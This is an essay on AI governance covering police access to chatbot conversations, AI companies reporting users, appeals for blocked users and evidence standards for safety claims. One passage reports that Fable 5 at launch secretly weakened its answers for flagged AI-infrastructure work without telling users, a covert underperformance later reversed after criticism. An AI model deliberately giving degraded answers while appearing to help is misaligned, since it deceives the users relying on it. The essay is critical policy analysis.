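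An AI company could answer the same sort of request for everyone who had asked about a particular explosive. If 5,000 people had asked and one of them built a bomb, each would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the bomber, which is far too low for probable cause. The Denver request was much narrower, since few people have a reason to look up one private house shortly before it burns. A judge should ask how many innocent people a request will expose, and should hear an opposing lawyer when the number is large. The AI company can object too, but it may not want to spend money or risk political goodwill to protect a stranger's privacy.

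The FBI's experience is relevant once the police have the conversations. They may well use an AI model to search them, and an officer could ask it whether the teacher had ever mentioned drugs. That would be a new search for a different crime, even if it looks like an ordinary question to an assistant. The software should block questions outside the warrant by default, require a written reason for each new search, and log every search, including those made through filters and summaries, for an independent auditor.

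### Live facial recognition in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes. They may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act, such as murder, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them.

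Each use of the facial recognition system needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The police must submit a reasoned request, and the authority needs objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit how long and where the police can search, and for whom. In an urgent case the police may start first but must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the system's output alone, which is sensible because facial recognition makes mistakes.

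These rules reproduce most features of a warrant, but particularity works less well. A warrant for the teacher's house keeps the police out of her neighbours' houses. A camera looking for one suspect has to scan the face of everyone who walks past, so naming the suspect limits whom the police may identify but not whom they scan. Limits on time and area therefore matter more. A judge could reasonably allow two hours at one railway station and refuse a month across a whole city.

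The police must report each use to two regulators, but Article 5 doesn't give the people scanned a right to be told individually, and it doesn't require anyone to argue against the request. The 24-hour exception makes sense when the police are searching for a kidnapped child, but it could also let them scan a demonstration and ask permission after it has ended. Regulators should check how often the police claim urgency and how often the authority later refuses permission.

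The Act provides for annual reports on how many requests the authorities decided and with what result. The FBI has resisted keeping a similar record for its most sensitive searches. Its deputy director has to approve searches for politicians and journalists, but the bureau doesn't track the requests he turns down. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended tracking them, the FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough to keep the record.

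The police may also be able to avoid Article 5 by waiting, because it covers live identification and a separate article covers recorded footage. Under that separate article, police have 48 hours to request authorisation and can get it from an administrative authority that need not be independent. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency could scan the same station under whatever rules its country sets.

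## Deciding when an AI company should report a user to the police

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been describing gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended telling the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's leaders closed the account but decided not to tell the police. In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required before reporting a user. O'Leary also disclosed that the killer had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

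On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, human reviewers judged them serious, and the company told the authorities (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). Deputies arrested her at home on a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She told them she used Claude like a diary. According to a Tom's Hardware headline linked by Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), this was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

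In a police referral, an AI company tells the police about a user's conversation without being asked. The two cases show what can go wrong when a company stays silent and when it reports a user, but not how often. Nobody knows how many other people wrote similar things to ChatGPT in 2025 and hurt no one, or whether the woman in Florida would have attacked anybody.

### Searching first and suspecting afterwards

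To get a search warrant, police must first convince a judge that they have grounds for suspicion. An AI company's software scans everyone's conversations before the company suspects anyone, and the company decides for itself whether the evidence it finds is good enough to pass on to the police.

American constitutional limits on searches apply to the government rather than private companies, so the police can generally use what a company finds and voluntarily reports. If a government ordered the company to search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and apply those limits.

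A referral can still be justified. An employee who reads a user's plan for a murder has the same reason to report it as a neighbour who overhears one. But a company that monitors all its users' conversations needs stricter rules about what it reports to the police than someone who overhears a single conversation.

### Five stages and eight criteria

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at rules for when to report a user. It starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information respects privacy only if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

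Reporting a user to the police can involve five stages. In the *conversation*, the model uses the user's words to write a reply. In *detection*, software searches the words for signs of danger. In *review*, an employee reads them. In *referral*, the police receive them, perhaps with the user's account details. In *subsequent use*, prosecutors and courts may use them to punish the user. Each stage needs its own justification, so a good reason to warn the police about a possible shooting isn't automatically a good reason to imprison someone for what they typed.

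Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. To rule on the charge there, a court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot qualifies merely because the company's staff can read it.

Cheon and colleagues then set out eight criteria, based partly on American rules for health records, stored communications and psychotherapists. To be justified, a referral must meet the "required" criteria, and also the "presumptive" ones unless it falls under a narrow exception the company has published in advance. The "recommended" criteria add protection. In October 2026 the researchers compared these criteria with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

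| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| 2. The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| 3. An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| 4. A person decides, on facts in the conversation, using factors published in advance | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide; no company publishes the deciding facts |
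| 5. The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm doesn't go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI excludes self-harm |
| 6. The company passes on only what is necessary and says what kinds of information it shares | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| 7. The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user for it | Recommended | Not assessed, since this is the state's job |
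| 8. Users know the criteria and procedure beforehand, and learn of a referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure; no company promises notice afterwards |

Several of the better results depend on which of a company's documents takes precedence, and none of the six companies says which does. OpenAI's safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy also allows it to share information with governments to protect its own property. If the privacy policy takes precedence, no company limits referrals to serious or imminent harm.

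Five of the companies already say they will generally tell users when a government requests their data, so it is hard to defend in principle the lack of a similar promise when a company reports a user on its own initiative. Google also says it will notify users once it learns that an emergency has passed, and it could extend that practice to the reports it initiates.

Three of the researchers independently judged 48 items and all agreed on 41. They also helped design the criteria, so their agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently but doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones. The study also measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. For example, human reviewers reportedly read the Florida messages, although Anthropic doesn't state in its documents that a person decides on referrals.

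Those documents are hard to interpret even for professionals, so an ordinary user has little chance of working out which provision applies. Dellinger links the Florida report to an emergency exception in Anthropic's policy on government requests. Cheon and colleagues think that exception applies only when a government has asked for information. They point instead to Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property, and to its terms of service, which reserve a right to report users at its "sole discretion".

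### Therapists, email providers and images of child abuse

In 1969 a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California now limits this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

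The Tarasoff rule rightly aims to protect the potential victim, since a report to the police may achieve nothing. Its threshold would also exclude most angry talk. But a therapist has professional training, has usually met the patient several times and can ask more questions, whereas a company's reviewer has a transcript and may not know whether it is fiction. Lior's proposal, as described by Cheon and colleagues, would therefore give AI companies only a narrow duty, which courts would apply case by case.

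The Stored Communications Act generally forbids email providers to volunteer the contents of messages to the government. If they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, the Act allows them to disclose communications relating to that emergency, but doesn't require them to. The same limits on which harms justify disclosure and what can be disclosed would suit chatbots well, whether or not the Act covers them. The exception does less to hold providers accountable, because they don't have to tell the user or publish how often their fears turn out to be wrong.

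American law requires a provider that learns of an apparent image of child sexual abuse to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The duty applies even when no danger is imminent, but it doesn't require the provider to search for images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day.

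A duty to report works better for these images than for violent text. The image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise copies of known images, whereas a violent sentence may be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue. The organisation in the middle is worth borrowing, because it could spare local police from dealing separately with every AI company. But Grossman and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that, even with that organisation in place, poor-quality reports and sheer volume were overloading the police.

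### A duty to report or permission to report

The best argument for a duty to report is that a company free to choose may stay silent for selfish reasons. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer. OpenAI denies this. Whether or not the claims are true, people who manage a company's reputation have a conflict of interest in such a decision.

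A legal duty to report might not have prevented the shooting, though. If the law had required companies to report imminent and credible threats, OpenAI could still have concluded that this case didn't qualify. The attack came about eight months after the company closed the account, so even a careful reviewer might not have judged an attack to be imminent. A lower threshold would probably have led to a report, but it would also have led to reports on everyone else who wrote similar things. No one knows what the police would have done with a report.

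A duty to report also creates the opposite bias, because a company that faces a large fine for each threat it misses and no penalty for a mistaken report will report whenever it is in doubt. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes a similar argument about a Canadian bill with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. Most of the extra reports would be about harmless people, which would leave officers less time for the dangerous ones. Police visits can also go badly. Marks warned in 2019 that automated detection of suicide risk could lead to confrontations with the police or needless confinement in hospital.

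People may also stop asking for help. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots. Some patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear being forced into treatment, which is a closer parallel. In a 2014 comparison of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided the subject. One comparison of states isn't conclusive, but a duty to report could plausibly cause deaths as well as prevent them.

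On this evidence, a law that allows AI companies to report users in narrow circumstances seems better than one that requires them to report, provided that it also requires them to review serious threats properly and record the reasons for their decisions.

### Changes since Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months before her letter, so at least some of the change probably came before the shooting. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to report them. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in 2025. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems.

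OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process. Software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and the most serious cases get a longer investigation using "structured criteria", which the notice doesn't list. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Flexible criteria will probably miss fewer attackers, but they make it harder for users to predict what will lead to a report.

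In March Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request was understandable so soon after the killings. But when a minister asks a company to go back through private conversations for the police, the company is no longer reporting users entirely on its own initiative, which strengthens the case for involving a judge.

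Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill covers social media and chatbots and would create a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission (DLA Piper, 2026). On 19 November, experts were still urging MPs to pass it (The Canadian Press, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

The chatbot duties in the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada don't include reporting anyone to the police. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This is a sensible first response to someone desperate or enraged, but a determined attacker can ignore it.

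The bill deals with police referrals through disclosure. Each company would have to give the regulator its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. It would also have to publish a version without the circumstances. That version may leave out confidential commercial or technical information, which a company could try to use to keep its criteria secret. Parliament could prevent that by stating that the criteria must always be public.

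Courts may act before Parliament does. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and the province's attorney general says the company refused to give it the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A ruling that OpenAI should have warned somebody could create a duty to warn for AI companies, much as the Tarasoff case did for therapists.

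### A model rule

A workable rule could combine most of the criteria from Cheon and colleagues with safeguards against the conflict of interest that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege:

1. *Threshold.* A company may report a user only if facts in the conversation show a serious and imminent risk that the user will kill or badly injure an identifiable person, group or people at a particular place. If the target or timing is unclear, it may report only when the user intends an attack, could realistically carry it out and has made concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for it. Fiction and angry outbursts without a plan don't qualify. The company directs people at risk of suicide to crisis services.
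2. *Human reviewer.* A trained person reads the surrounding conversation and decides, with expert help in hard cases. Staff responsible for sales, publicity or government relations take no part. Anyone who overrules a recommendation to report must record why, and an outside reviewer checks those records.
3. *Minimum disclosure.* The company sends only the relevant excerpts and the details needed to find the user or protect the target. The police need a warrant for anything else, and prosecutors need a judge's permission before using the excerpts to punish the user for the words themselves.
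4. *Later notice.* The company tells the user what it sent and why within 90 days. A judge can extend the delay if notice would endanger someone or damage an investigation.
5. *Published counts.* Twice a year the company publishes how many conversations its software flagged, how many people reviewed, how many it reported in each country and how often managers overruled their staff. The police tell the company how many reports turned out to involve a real danger, and it publishes that number too.

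The Florida messages, as reported, would probably meet this threshold, because they named a target, suggested an immediate attack and mentioned a new gun. Anthropic could have sent the police those messages and the woman's address, but not the rest of what she called her diary. The Tumbler Ridge conversations are harder to judge because the public hasn't seen them. In June 2025, this rule would have required OpenAI's leaders to write down why they disagreed with the employees who wanted to call the police, and someone outside the company to read their reasons.

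## Giving blocked users notice, reasons and an appeal

Most people an AI company blocks get an answer from a weaker model, fail an identity check or find their account closed, and never come to the attention of the police. Some of these decisions are mistakes, and the person affected is often the first to know. But explanations and appeals take staff time, and attackers can learn from them, so a company has to decide how much procedure to provide for each kind of decision.

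### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts decide what notice and hearing the government owes people by using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered. The letter gave the agency's reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He disputed part of it, but the government stopped his benefits. He could have asked for a hearing afterwards, but he sued instead, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his benefits stopped.

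The court said judges should weigh three things:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much extra procedure would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

As a rough rule, an extra step is worth adding if it prevents more harm than it costs. For example, if a second review costs $50 and lowers the chance of a wrongful decision from 10% to 2%, it is worth doing whenever a wrongful decision does more than $625 of harm ($50 divided by 0.08).

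Eldridge lost. The majority thought disabled workers usually need their benefits less than people on welfare do, and that a hearing adds little when a decision depends on routine medical reports. He had also been able to reply in writing, and would have received back pay if he had won later. But a decision after a hearing took more than a year, and Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had already lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. The test can easily give the wrong result if the people applying it underestimate what someone stands to lose.

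Six years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had required a hearing before New York City cut off anyone's welfare. The city already gave seven days' notice with reasons and let people send a written statement to a senior official. The court found this inadequate because a mistaken cutoff could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Recipients had to be able to speak in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. They also had to get reasons from someone who had not made the original decision. The court accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later if the public is in danger, as when they seize food unfit to eat.

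These cases bind governments, not companies. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for free speech in 2019, holding that the private operator of a public-access television channel was not subject to the First Amendment (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck*). An AI company therefore owes its users notice or an appeal only if a statute, a contract or its own policy requires it. The woman in West Virginia whom Katyal describes could rely on due process because she was losing a government benefit, even though a contractor supplied the algorithm. Still, companies face the same trade-off as governments, and the three questions are a good way to think about it.

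### Fallbacks

A fallback does little harm to a harmless user. The risk of error is high, since nearly all the flags in the earlier example of a million sessions were wrong. But reading all the flagged sessions would take thousands of hours, and by the time a reviewer reached one, its user would probably have finished the task. Individual appeals are therefore a poor use of staff time. Software can tell the user about the fallback immediately, with almost no effort from staff.

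When a request triggers a fallback, the user should get a notice, a broad reason such as "biology", and a button for reporting mistakes. Staff can read a sample of the reports and correct the classifier, which helps everyone who asks similar questions. An attacker learns little from a broad reason that they couldn't find out with a few test questions.

Anthropic now does most of this for Fable 5. Users see a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which one answered. They can switch back, edit their message and try again, or report a mistake, although Anthropic doesn't promise to reply. The classifiers also read files, search results and the model's memory of the user, so people can trigger them with text they didn't write. Telling those people which source caused the flag would help. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks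 before the model answers, including those in biology. Refunding harmless users would be a cheap remedy.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards limited the model's help with work such as designing chips or infrastructure for training leading AI models, without giving users notice. The company was worried about speeding up other developers who might build similarly dangerous models without adequate precautions.

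*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description from the system card, a 319-page safety document Anthropic published with the model. When a classifier flagged this kind of work, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful, which it could do by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

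The system card disclosed the safeguard, but users could not tell when it had affected them. A researcher doing harmless work who received weakened code might have spent days looking for their own mistake. Even users the safeguard never affected had reason to wonder whether it had caused a bad answer.

The policy drew criticism within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought the policy helped those who say AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while hindering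 anyone else who tried to do the same.

Anthropic apologised and explained its reasoning in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records the new policy on 11 June. Flagged requests now go visibly to an Opus model, and developers who use Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal with a reason. According to Goldman, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

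Anthropic's argument has some merit, because every visible block gives an attacker information. But the company had made its safeguards for hacking and biology visible from the start, even though misuse in those areas could do at least as much harm. Its claim of very few false positives was also hard to check, since people could not complain about a safeguard that was hidden from them.

Visible fallbacks may be better than secretly weakened answers even if they produce more false positives, because a user who knows about a fallback can at least use another tool. If a secretly weakened answer hurts a harmless user ten times as much as a visible fallback, the visible version can wrongly flag up to ten times as many people before it does more harm overall. The figure of ten is a guess.

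The change dealt with the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the notices and said it would be better to drop this category of refusals.

### Refused verification

Being refused verification usually harms people more than a fallback does, because it can keep a security researcher from the best tools for months. There are also far fewer refusals than fallbacks to review. The risk of error depends on the reason for the refusal. A blurred photo is easy to fix, but a wrong judgement about someone's suitability requires another person to look at the case. As in Eldridge's case, most of the evidence is in documents, so a written appeal should be enough.

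In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that verification for Daybreak did not allow retries or appeals. By November it was letting applicants try again if the verification page offered them another attempt. Support staff still can't override a result, grant access or give details of the checks behind it.

Users refused access to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme have complained on its forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said they had passed the identity check but could not get access, although Anthropic's programme had approved them immediately. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), an approved user lost access through a technical fault in OpenAI's process and reapplied as instructed, but the new check found them ineligible. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification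 after Persona verification*, another user asked whether anyone had compared the successful identity check with the failure in OpenAI's records, and said support never answered.

These complaints don't show how often verification goes wrong, because people who got access without trouble have little reason to post. OpenAI may also have had good reasons, unknown to the applicants, for some refusals. But an OpenAI reply in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* confirms that staff could not override or explain a refusal, and that applicants could not appeal.

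The refusal message that several users quote says that either OpenAI could not verify the person's identity or the account is ineligible, so the applicant can't tell whether a better photo would help. It tells anyone who suspects a mistake to contact support, but support can't correct one. OpenAI has a good reason to hide how it detects forged documents, but it could say which requirement the applicant failed without revealing that.

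Withdrawing someone's access should require more care than turning down a new applicant, because people build their work around a tool. American law makes a similar distinction for driving licences. Before a state revokes one over an accident, it must hold at least a limited hearing on whether the driver was probably at fault. When OpenAI found the flaw in its verification process, it could have let affected users keep their access for a few weeks while it rechecked them, except for anyone it had a specific reason to think was dangerous.

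### Closed accounts

Someone whose account is closed can lose years of conversations and files, and a small firm may lose the model its product depends on. Most people can move to a competitor, so the loss is rarely as bad as losing welfare, though the firm's loss may come close. If the AI company suspects an attack is in progress, it should suspend the account first and hear from the user afterwards, as with the unfit food.

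Reviewing appeals takes less work than it may seem, because innocent users are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly, and 400 of the innocent users and 1,100 of the other 9,500 appeal. At half an hour each, reviewing the appeals would take 750 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 closures would take 5,000. Even if reviewers recognised only half of the innocent users who appealed, the reviews would take less than four hours per restored account.

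| Consequence | Notice | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Immediately, on the screen | The category, such as biology | A report button, with staff reading a sample |
| Refused verification | With the decision | The requirement the applicant failed | A second person considers new documents and can overturn the result |
| Closed account | When the company suspends or closes it | The rule broken and the conversations that broke it | Someone new decides by a deadline, then an outside body if the user still disagrees |

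The company may have to withhold some of the evidence about a closed account, for example if it would reveal how to get past a classifier. An outside reviewer who has agreed to keep that evidence secret could examine it instead.

### Whether fair procedure builds trust

Companies might also hope that fair procedures will make people trust them. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that people accept decisions and obey the law largely because they think the authorities treat them fairly, and less because they fear punishment. In his account, a procedure feels fair when people can tell their side and the official seems neutral, respectful and well-meaning. He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts acted fairly also tended to see them as more legitimate.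 But surveys like this leave it unclear which belief causes the other, since people who already trust the police may remember the same encounter as fairer.

The criminologist Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, including Tyler, tested the theory in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned 30 of 60 roadside alcohol-testing operations to use a script. Officers told drivers that the stops were random, talked about deaths on the roads, asked for the drivers' views and thanked them. The script lengthened a typical stop from about 25 seconds to about 90. Drivers who heard it rated the encounter as fairer and had slightly better opinions of the police in general. However, only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire.

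Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar experiment with Scottish traffic police in the winter of 2013–14, but it didn't reproduce these benefits. Drivers stopped by officers using the new approach were less satisfied than drivers in the comparison group and had less trust in the officers who stopped them. The response rate was even lower, at about 7%. The researchers later talked to the officers and found that the trial had been poorly communicated and that officers resented how managers had treated them. Scottish drivers already thought well of ordinary stops, which left less room for improvement.

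The Scottish result doesn't refute Tyler, because the officers may not have done what the researchers intended. But an AI company that adds polite wording to its refusals could easily make the same mistake, especially if its support staff have no power to help. Neither trial tested appeals or measured whether the police made correct decisions. A good script could also raise trust in a police force that doesn't deserve it, which is the problem O'Neill warns about. Finding and correcting errors is a stronger reason to offer appeals than raising trust.

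### The Houston teachers' scores

Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a statistical program called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The private company SAS owned the program and kept its calculations secret, even from the district.

The teachers' union sued. During the case, the district conceded that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. It had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. An ordinary data-entry error could therefore go uncorrected for reasons unrelated to the teacher it affected.

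In May 2017 a federal judge let the union's due process claim go to trial, without finding that any particular score was wrong. He rejected the idea that SAS had to publish its program. He reasoned that if a secret program was incompatible with fair procedure, the district should stop using it for such decisions and SAS could keep its secrets. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

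The same solution would suit AI companies. Anthropic can use a classifier to trigger fallbacks and keep its details secret, but it should not permanently close an account because of a flag that neither the user nor an outside reviewer can check.

Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that other challenges to government algorithms have also exposed flaws in the systems themselves. But these challenges can take years. Police arrested Francisco Arteaga for robbery after a facial recognition match, and he spent nearly four years in jail before trial while fighting for information about the software. A right to challenge a decision protects people much less if they suffer its full consequences while they wait.

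### Platform appeals under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok much of what the table above recommends. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the answer entirely to software. A user who still disagrees can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

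According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems over roughly two years from 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These are not error rates for all moderation, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and some won because the platform never sent the independent body the disputed post. But 30% of 165 million is almost 50 million reversed decisions, many of which would probably have stood if nobody had complained. The independent bodies, by contrast, have reached only a tiny share of users, perhaps because few people know about them.

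AI companies appear to reverse far fewer decisions than the platforms do. Only a few percent of appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded in 2025, according to the company's figures. Its bans may be more accurate, or its reviewers may be more reluctant to admit mistakes. An outside body could find out which by reviewing a random sample of the rejected appeals.

The EU's appeal rules cover services that spread users' content to the public, so they probably don't apply to most private conversations with a chatbot. With some changes, lawmakers could extend them to decisions to close an AI account or refuse to verify a user. An appeal body that judges social media posts may not know whether a request about a virus is dangerous, and it would need secure ways to handle the material. The body's decisions would not be binding, so the company should also have to publish how often it ignored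 them.

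## Testing the evidence that a tool works and is safe

The Houston teachers could not check the program that scored them, and jurors have similar difficulty checking a lie detector result or a microscopic hair comparison. American judges therefore decide first whether jurors may hear technical evidence. An AI company's claim that its safeguards work is also technical evidence, although it usually goes to customers and officials instead of a jury.

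### Frye and Daubert

In 1922 James Frye stood trial in Washington for a murder he had confessed to and then denied. An early polygraph test based on his blood pressure supported the denial, but the judge refused to let the jury hear about it. An appeals court agreed the next year because the method had not gained general acceptance among scientists in the field. Issues in Science and Technology explains this requirement of general acceptance, known as the "Frye test", as a response to the fear that supposedly objective evidence would sway jurors.

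Under the Frye test, judges don't have to assess the science themselves, but the result depends on whose acceptance of a method they consider. The test can also keep a sound new method out of court for years.

The Supreme Court gave federal judges a different test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges now look at the method itself and consider:

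- whether anyone can test it, and has;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for carrying it out;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must show that the expert more likely than not used a reliable method and applied it reliably. No single factor decides whether a method is reliable. If the judge admits the evidence, the other side can still challenge it in front of the jury. Some states, including New York, have kept the Frye test.

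### The polygraph and the microscope

American courts have mostly excluded polygraph evidence, but this did little to stop people from using the polygraph elsewhere. In 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million polygraph tests a year to decide whom to hire. Congress did not ban most private employers from doing this until 1988.

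Screening for rare offenders can harm many innocent people. In 2003 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even if it were more accurate than the evidence suggested. An AI company that uses a classifier to close accounts can wrongly flag innocent users in the same way, because it doesn't have to convince a judge first.

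Microscopic hair comparison had the opposite history. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects, and judges let them testify. In 2015 the FBI published early results from a review of cases from before 2000. Examiners' testimony had helped the prosecution in 268 of the trials reviewed so far, and it contained errors in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, 33 of them in cases with errors. Nine had already been executed.

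Most of the errors were overstatements. An examiner could honestly say that two hairs looked alike, but nobody knew how many other people's hair would look the same. At Santae Tribble's murder trial, the prosecutor suggested there might be only one chance in 10 million that a hair from the killer's mask belonged to someone else. Tribble spent more than two decades in prison before DNA tests showed that none of the hairs was his and that one came from a dog.

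The 96% is a rate of bad testimony, not of wrongful convictions, because many of these defendants also faced other evidence. A 2002 FBI study is a better guide to the method's accuracy. In it, DNA tests contradicted 9 of 80 matches made with a microscope, or 11%.

Courts probably treated the two methods differently because they asked psychologists and physiologists about the polygraph but relied mainly on hair examiners to judge hair comparison. The psychologists and physiologists could do their jobs without the polygraph, while the hair examiners had little reason to doubt their own work. Applying Daubert should have revealed that hair comparison lacked a known error rate, but many judges kept admitting it after 1993 because earlier judges had.

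Measuring an error rate isn't especially hard. In a 2011 study, researchers gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, without telling them which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger. By then American courts had been accepting fingerprint evidence for about a century.

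### The Post Office and Horizon

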